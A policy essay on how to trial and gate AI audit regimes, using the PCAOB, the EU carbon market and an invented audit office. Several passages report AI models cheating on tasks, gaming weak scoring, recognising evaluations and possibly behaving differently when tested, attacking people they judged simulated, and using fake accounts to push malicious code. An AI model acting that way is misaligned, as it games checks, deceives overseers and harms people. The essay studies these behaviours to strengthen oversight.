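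Organisers can imitate some of this pressure. They could give auditors a finding known to be correct and promise the company's lawyers and product managers a bonus for getting it withdrawn. Counting the withdrawals would show how easily auditors give way in an argument, but not how many would give way to keep next year's contract.

A more realistic trial would use an actual release, with a contract that delays it by a week if the auditors report a serious problem. Few companies would sign, but one such trial would provide better evidence than a dozen exercises with no release at stake. Even if the auditors found nothing, everyone would have worked under the threat of a delay.

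### Learning what the auditors check

Auditors usually check a proxy for what the regulator cares about, such as whether incident reports are complete or whether a model cheats on particular tasks. The proxy may be a good guide during a pilot, but once passing matters, companies learn what the auditors check and focus their effort on it. KPMG used leaked inspection lists, but honest companies adapt too, by fixing whatever the auditors looked at last year and neglecting the rest.

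Illinois's audits haven't begun, so there is no record of how frontier developers adapt to compulsory ones. AI models offer a rough comparison, because they too will take an easier route to a good score. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives AISI's results for five models, each of which made 475 attempts at hacking tasks. The models took shortcuts that were outside the task or against its rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts. When AISI asked them about the shortcuts afterwards, they called them wrong less than half the time.

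A model can also improve on a test without improving much elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an example from a few days' work, which it describes as very tentative. On a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had an accidental flaw in its scoring, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. An auditor who saw only the first result would have thought cheating had fallen by two thirds.

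The obvious remedy is to keep some checks secret. Auditors could write 40 checks, announce 20 chosen at random and keep the rest secret. If a company passed 95% of the announced checks and 70% of the secret ones, the 25-point gap would be a fairly direct measure of how much it had adapted to the announced ones, though 20 checks of each kind would give only a rough estimate. The pilot should measure this gap while the results have no consequences, so the regulator can see whether it widens later.

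Unannounced checks become less effective with repetition, because a company that has faced one will expect it next time, so somebody has to keep designing new ones. Surprise visits are also difficult at a frontier developer, where visitors need security clearance and an escort. An auditor already working with the company could more simply ask, without notice, for the previous day's logs. The company would have little time to tidy them up, but this wouldn't catch a company that keeps its worst work out of the logs.

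### A model that suspects a test

A model may recognize an unannounced check even if nobody at the company knows about it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the institute has learned from testing models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

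A rough calculation shows how much it could matter if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of real situations of a certain kind. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is only about 1%, so a clean result is strong evidence against such a model. But suppose it recognises 96% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, while still misbehaving in 20% of the rest. It will then misbehave in only 0.8% of test runs, and the chance of 20 clean runs rises to 85%. Testers would need about 370 runs, instead of 14, for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

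This is a worst case, and nothing in AISI's figure shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the imaginary model. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates these steps, pointing out that a model can internally represent the difference between tests and real use without changing its behaviour. The suspicion can also be reasonable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, note that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model given such a task might therefore suspect a test without intending to do anything harmful.

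The 96% figure weakens a clean result because testers can no longer assume that the model would have acted the same way if it hadn't suspected a test. The evidence on whether it would have is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves.

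Robot tests provide an example of the weaker kind. *SayDo* (2026) reports that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the danger may have been easier to see in the episodes that looked more like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then poured the liquid anyway, because it decided that the testers probably wanted it to.

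A model's beliefs about what testers want may matter more than whether it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its results improved substantially when it was told correctly what the test measured, and worsened substantially when it was told something false about this.

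This seems to conflict with another of peralice's results. When peralice added a line to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. But the line also included the words "measures agent behaviour", a strong hint about the benchmark's purpose, so the two findings may agree. Either way, auditors can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from a model's score, because even the direction of the error varies.

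Experts with good access can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated AISI's July 2026 test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has hardly estimated the effect of such awareness. Anthropic found that awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but according to cheema, the company gave little indication of whether those choices became safer or by how much.

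Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought nobody real was involved. That seems right, because a model that is careless about whether its victims exist could make the same mistake outside a test.

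### More realistic tests

AISI has tried to make its tests look more like ordinary work. Souly and colleagues built a simulated version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and compared it with records of AISI's own staff using the real one. When the simulation contained ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the two apart only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still tell that scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests, because the task itself gave them away. A more realistic setting therefore helps least with the rare, dangerous situations that matter most.

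Testers also cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. This is a good way to find contrived tests, but the report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### New models, old trials

A trial of an oversight procedure always uses particular models, so its lessons can expire. AISI's lapsed judgement about internet access before the July 2026 incident is one example. Models' awareness of being tested can also change quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, saw this awareness among Chinese models rise from near zero to close to American levels in a few months. The sentence that cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%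 had barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%, so a trial with Fable 5.1 would have suggested that auditors needn't worry about such hints.

The exact size of these changes is uncertain, because awareness depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on Neo Research's measure, but a pre-release version mentioned the possibility of a test in only 13% to 17% of Souly and colleagues' cases. Neither figure should be combined with the 96% for Mythos 5.2 to infer a trend. Still, the direction is fairly clear. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how models might become harder to audit. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor had weakened, some faster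 than AISI had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

The best remedy is to repeat at least part of the trial with each generation of models. Auditors could rerun a fixed set of planted faults to see whether their miss rate has changed, and add a few new ones to cover abilities that the previous model lacked. The fixed set becomes less useful if it leaks or if the new model has learned from published descriptions of it.

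OpenAI has tested an easier kind of repetition. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, stopped each at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to predict how the new model would behave after release. Because the conversations were real, the new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as it did in ordinary use.

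The method was good at predicting large changes. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a conventional set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. It also badly underestimated one form of cheating, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when there were 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the test set-up and the real product, and calculate that without those differences no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

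The sample is also self-selected, since it includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and it leaves out business customers. The method is harder to apply to agents, because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Ordinary conversations contain few of the emergencies that a safety test should cover, so replaying them can supplement staged tests but not replace them. An outside auditor could try the method without OpenAI's private records, because public collections of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions.

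Auditors could also copy the method by writing down, before each release, how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour, leaving the forecast with someone outside the company, and scoring it after a few months of real use. The company would have to share enough data to score the forecast, so the auditors should put that in the contract before they start.

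## When should a trial lead to more authority, and is there time for one?

Regulators seldom set conditions, or gates, that an oversight institution must meet before it gains more authority. The PCAOB, which inspects US audit firms, and the EU's carbon market both began with a trial, but each moved to full scale on a date lawmakers had already chosen. Their early years show which problems regulators can fix during a trial before such a date and which ones a gate might have caught.

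### Sixty-four audits

US law required the PCAOB to inspect the largest audit firms every year, starting in 2004. The PCAOB first carried out limited inspections of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, with their consent, between June and December 2003. According to the PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004), it wanted a baseline understanding of how the firms controlled audit quality, and a foundation for the full inspections.

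The inspectors looked at only 16 audits per firm. William McDonough, the PCAOB's chairman, called the conclusions tentative for that reason, as Aguilar and Rankin report in *PCAOB discovers Big 4 deficiencies*. But that was enough to expose some errors, such as the firms missing cases in which clients recorded short-term debt as long-term, which can make a company look better able to pay its bills.

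The trial's most useful product was probably a better rule. In June 2004, the PCAOB's chairman told Congress that the inspections had raised a concern that auditors put too little emphasis on documenting their work. The PCAOB was writing a documentation standard at the time and used what its inspectors had learned. But a trial can improve a rule without revealing how somebody might abuse it. The standard still allowed the 45-day window in which KPMG revised some of its files in 2016.

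The trial could hardly have stopped the full programme. Inspectors began the 2004 fieldwork in early May, but in late June the PCAOB was still waiting for the four firms to respond to its draft reports on 2003. It published the final reports in August. Meanwhile, it planned to increase its reviews from 64 audits to more than 500 at the same four firms, and to add about 150 at the next four.

The trial also hadn't included any of the hundreds of smaller firms, most of which the PCAOB had to inspect once every three years. Roughly 900 firms were subject to inspection, which implies about 300 inspections a year. Compliance Week reports that the PCAOB completed only 99 in 2004 and was significantly behind schedule. It could still catch up later in the cycle, but lawmakers might have prevented the backlog with a gate, such as requiring the PCAOB to finish 30 small firms on time before the three-year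 cycle started for the rest.

### A price that fell to zero

The EU's carbon market limits emissions by issuing a fixed number of permits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. A power station or factory must hand in a permit for every tonne it emits, and can buy permits from other sites or sell its own. The EU ran a trial phase from 2005 to 2007, before a main phase in which it had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) calls the trial phase a rehearsal, but it was the first step of a staged rollout, because some 12,000 sites had to take part and faced a penalty of €40 for every tonne they failed to cover.

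Governments had no reliable emissions data, so they based the number of permits on estimates. The National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009) reports that they issued permits for 6,542 million tonnes over the three years, while the sites emitted 6,093 million, leaving about 7% of the permits unused. The surplus became clear in April 2006, when several countries published their first verified figures. According to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006), the price of a permit fell from €30 to €11.50 in about a week. It reached zero in 2007.

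A surplus was always quite likely, and nobody needed a trial to foresee it. Ellerman and Joskow point out that governments aimed to cut emissions by only 1% or 2%, whereas weather and economic growth can move emissions by as much as 5% to 10%.

The mistake did limited damage because the trial's permits expired when the trial ended. Ellerman and Joskow consider this expiry a major design flaw, since companies left with useless permits had every reason to sell them for almost nothing. But it also kept the surplus out of the main phase, and permits for that phase continued to trade at around €20. An AI audit regime could adopt the same rule by making every clean report from a trial expire when the trial ends.

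The verified figures also arrived in time to help the EU set the limits for the main phase. Those limits, settled in late 2007, were about 13% below the trial's limits and 6% below actual emissions in 2005. Ellerman and Joskow expected that surpluses would no longer be a problem. Then the 2008 financial crisis cut emissions, and the European Commission acknowledges that a large surplus pushed down the price throughout the main phase.

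The EU had repaired the data but not the underlying weakness. It still fixed the supply of permits years ahead and couldn't adjust it when demand fell. The market would have passed a gate that required good emissions data. A better gate would have tested whether the permit price would collapse if emissions fell by 10%. The people who write a gate have to work out why the trial went wrong, or the institution could pass by fixing the wrong thing.

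### An invented audit office

The following example and its numbers are invented. A country sets up a Frontier Audit Office to check whether six AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their models. The office starts with rehearsals, moves to real audits without sanctions, and ends with binding audits.

| Step | What the office may do | Condition for moving up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
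| Rehearsals, four months | Practise on the records of fictional companies | Miss at most 2 of 60 planted faults and wrongly flag at most 6 of 60 sound cases | Two failures force it to redesign its methods |
| Audits without sanctions, eight months | Examine the six companies and publish findings | Same marks, with the faults hidden in real records | Two failures return it to rehearsals |
| Binding audits, three years | Fine companies and delay a release by up to 14 days | None, but its powers expire unless the legislature renews them | Failing a short re-test and then a full one removes the fines and delays |

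The pass mark separates good teams from weak ones fairly well. A team that misses 2% of faults would meet the first condition 88% of the time, and a team that misses 10% would meet it only 5% of the time. A team that wrongly flags 20% of sound cases would exceed the limit on false alarms 97% of the time.

Unlimited retakes would defeat the purpose of the test, because the team that misses 10% of faults would eventually pass. Its chance of passing at least once is 24% with five attempts and 10% with two. Allowing two attempts also raises the good team's chance of meeting the first condition to 99%. Each attempt needs new faults, since the auditors will remember the old ones.

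In the second step, outsiders would design ten faults for each company, and a few senior employees would help hide them. The companies shouldn't design the faults themselves, because a company that dislikes audits could make its faults impossible to find, which would keep the office from passing and gaining more power. A company could do the same by handing over its records late, so the law should let the office fine companies for late records from the start of the second step. Only the office's power to punish what it finds in the records has to wait.

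The office would have to take a re-test every 12 months, after it misses a serious incident, and whenever a company starts using a much more capable model, even internally. "Much more capable" could mean completing a fifth more of a fixed set of tasks than any model in the last test. The short re-test has 30 planted faults, and the office fails if it misses more than two. If the office still misses only 2% of faults, it will pass 98% of the time. If its miss rate has risen to 20%, it will fail 96% of the time. But if the rate has risen to 10%, it will fail only 59% of the time, so the re-test is better at detecting a collapse than a gradual decline.

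If the office failed the short re-test, it would have to take a full test with 60 faults within two months. If it failed that too, it would lose its power to fine companies and delay releases, but it could still examine records and publish. Companies would still have to keep logs and report incidents, so they would remain under some oversight while the office recovered.

A national audit body with no role in the AI office should score the tests. If the audit body hasn't confirmed a pass by the deadline, the office should stay at its current step. This avoids the usual tendency to launch on schedule, but a legislature that never wanted binding audits could leave the office stuck for years. If the office fails twice, the law could therefore require a vote within 60 days on whether to repair, replace or abolish it.

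None of these tests would show whether inspectors were becoming too friendly with the companies. The three-year expiry is meant to address that problem. Before renewing the office's powers, legislators could ask how many inspectors had left to work for the companies and how often managers had softened a finding.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The invented office would need at least a year before it could fine anyone over a finding, and the companies might each replace their best model several times in that year. Deciding whether that wait is acceptable is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

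Early regulators can easily worry about the wrong thing. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities mainly feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

Audit rules pose a dilemma separate from the technology's. In a rule's first year, nobody knows whether it catches any problems. After five years, audit firms have trained staff and sold reports under it, and companies have organised their paperwork around it, so both have reason to defend the rule even if it is bad.

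### Binding rules first

One side in the dispute thinks AI is moving too fast for trials. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's AI testing centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. He wants public, standardised testing tools, built where and while developers work. Taylor doesn't oppose trials, but if the gap is widening as he describes, a year-long trial could end up approving methods that no longer work. Krywko likewise describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

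People on this side also suspect that companies and reluctant governments will use trials as an excuse for delay. The FDA's software pilot lasted five years and ended with no new system. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that waiting is itself a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. On this view, any mistakes in the rules can be corrected once the rules are in force. Ellerman and Joskow similarly thought the carbon market's trial phase showed that "the best can be the enemy of the good".

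The best reply is that correcting an institution already in operation can take a very long time. Contributors to The Regulatory Review concede that rules are often hard to agree on, so they tend to persist even when new evidence suggests they should change. In the EU carbon market, for example, the National Audit Office warned in March 2009 that companies might carry large numbers of spare permits into the next phase and weaken its limits. The EU's reserve for absorbing surplus permits didn't start operating until 2019.

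A trial also doesn't have to cause delay. The US market in sulphur dioxide permits had no trial phase and opened in January 1995, nearly six years after the government proposed it. The EU went from a proposed law to a working carbon market in just over three years. Ellerman and Joskow attribute the rush to the decision to hold a trial, which meant starting in 2005 instead of 2008. The haste caused problems, and only Denmark had a working permit registry on the first day. But without the trial, the EU might have had no carbon market until 2008.

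### Tests first

The other side thinks a bad audit can be worse than none. The UK's AI Security Institute was similarly cautious in 2024, when it considered the science too young to certify any model as safe. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the White House accord. The question is a good one, even though Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements.

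False assurance is the most immediate worry. An investor, a court or a minister may relax after reading a clean report from auditors who would have missed the problem. California's new law adds to the risk by letting courts take a recognised audit into account.

An early failure could also discredit oversight in general. When the carbon price crashed, a European Commission official defended the first phase as learning by doing, but said "that's been a bit forgotten", according to IEMA. If an AI audit regime missed a catastrophe, its defenders would probably find it even harder to remind people that it was only a trial. Still, the carbon market survived this embarrassing public failure. It helped that the EU had described the first phase as a trial from the start and had already scheduled the next one.

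The best reply to this side is that governments and companies won't wait while somebody tests the auditors. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June, and he wants an option between inaction and a shutdown. A frightened government that has no tested middle option may use a blunt one. The six companies in the White House accord are also about to hire auditors, tested or not, so the realistic choice for 2027 is whether anybody measures how those untested audits perform.

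### Both at once

A third group would impose some duties immediately and run trials alongside them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes reporting duties that gradually turn into stricter controls. Companies would first tell the government about their planned training runs, security, data centres and safety tests. Later, regulators might inspect the data centres and decide whether a high-risk model could be released. Internationally, Belfield proposes trials of data centre audits and inspections.

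Belfield was too optimistic about the United States in expecting the structures that governments had already built to create their own pressure for closing loopholes. One of the main foundations of the US structures was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote. Interim duties that depend on an executive order can disappear before a trial has produced any results. Belfield also thought that building the full set of institutions might take "years or decades", which may be too slow if, as some people think, there are only a few years to do it.

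Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin offer a more general method, experimentalist governance, which they developed largely from studying the EU. *Learning from Difference* (2008) describes it as a cycle. Central and local authorities agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local authorities pursue the goals in their own ways, but in return they must report their results and let their peers compare them. Everyone periodically revises the goals, measures and methods based on what they have learned.

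Illinois, California and the EU have already chosen different rules for overseeing AI. But nobody requires these governments to compare results, and they have no common measure for doing so. They could create one by agreeing on 60 planted faults for auditors under each system to look for. A government whose auditors missed 20 would then have to explain why to governments whose auditors missed five.

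Sabel and Zeitlin also discuss the "penalty default", a rule so unattractive that people would rather cooperate than live under it. For instance, a company that refused to join an audit trial might have to wait 60 days before releasing any new model. This would partly solve the problem of relying on volunteers, but it requires a government willing to enforce the wait.

The best reply to the third group is that the same few people have to run the trials and do the regular work, so designing planted faults leaves auditors less time to audit. The method also works only if there is time for several rounds and the early mistakes are survivable. It suits incomplete incident reports much better than it suits a model that could cause irreversible harm the first time an audit fails.

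The competition for staff would be less severe if the interim duties needed few auditors. Before anyone knows how good the auditors are, companies can keep logs that their agents can't alter, report serious incidents and preserve old models for later examination. These duties also create little false assurance, because nobody has declared the company safe. Until the auditors have passed a gate, a government should hold back verdicts, certificates and legal protection for companies that pass.

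### What would settle it?

Much of the dispute depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose serious problems arise at a steady rate and untested auditors catch half of them. A six-month trial would raise that to 80%, but audits would start only when it ends. After a year, untested auditors would have caught 50% of the problems and the tested ones only 40%, because they started late. The tested auditors would catch up after 16 months. If the trial raised the catch rate only to 60%, they would need three years to catch up.

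So testing first makes sense only if the audit method stays useful for long enough. If new models make it obsolete within a year, testing first is the worse choice in both cases. The case for starting immediately is also stronger if mistakes can be corrected quickly once audits are under way. An agency that can change its own criteria, as California's can, might get much of the trial's benefit without the delay, while a legislature that needs several years to amend a law would not.

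The calculation leaves out false assurance, which can reverse the answer. Auditors who miss half of the serious problems do more harm than good if trust in their clean reports more than doubles the damage from each missed problem. If they miss only a fifth, the damage would have to be more than five times as great. This assumes that a problem does no damage once auditors have found it, which favors the auditors, since companies seldom respond publicly to findings.

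The auditors' miss rate affects both calculations and is the easiest of these numbers to measure. If the six companies in the White House accord each let an outsider plant ten faults early in 2027, a regulator could have a rough figure within a few months. It would take longer to learn how quickly the miss rate worsens as models change, because someone would have to repeat the test on at least one newer generation. It is harder to establish whether people relax after a clean report, but researchers could check whether companies that pass an audit then cut their internal safety staff or get lower insurance premiums.

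A miss rate near 50% would be a reason to keep the audits but stop anyone from relying on them, so companies couldn't advertise a clean report or use it in court. A long trial would be hard to justify if the miss rate were near 5%, at least for the kinds of fault the organisers had thought to plant.
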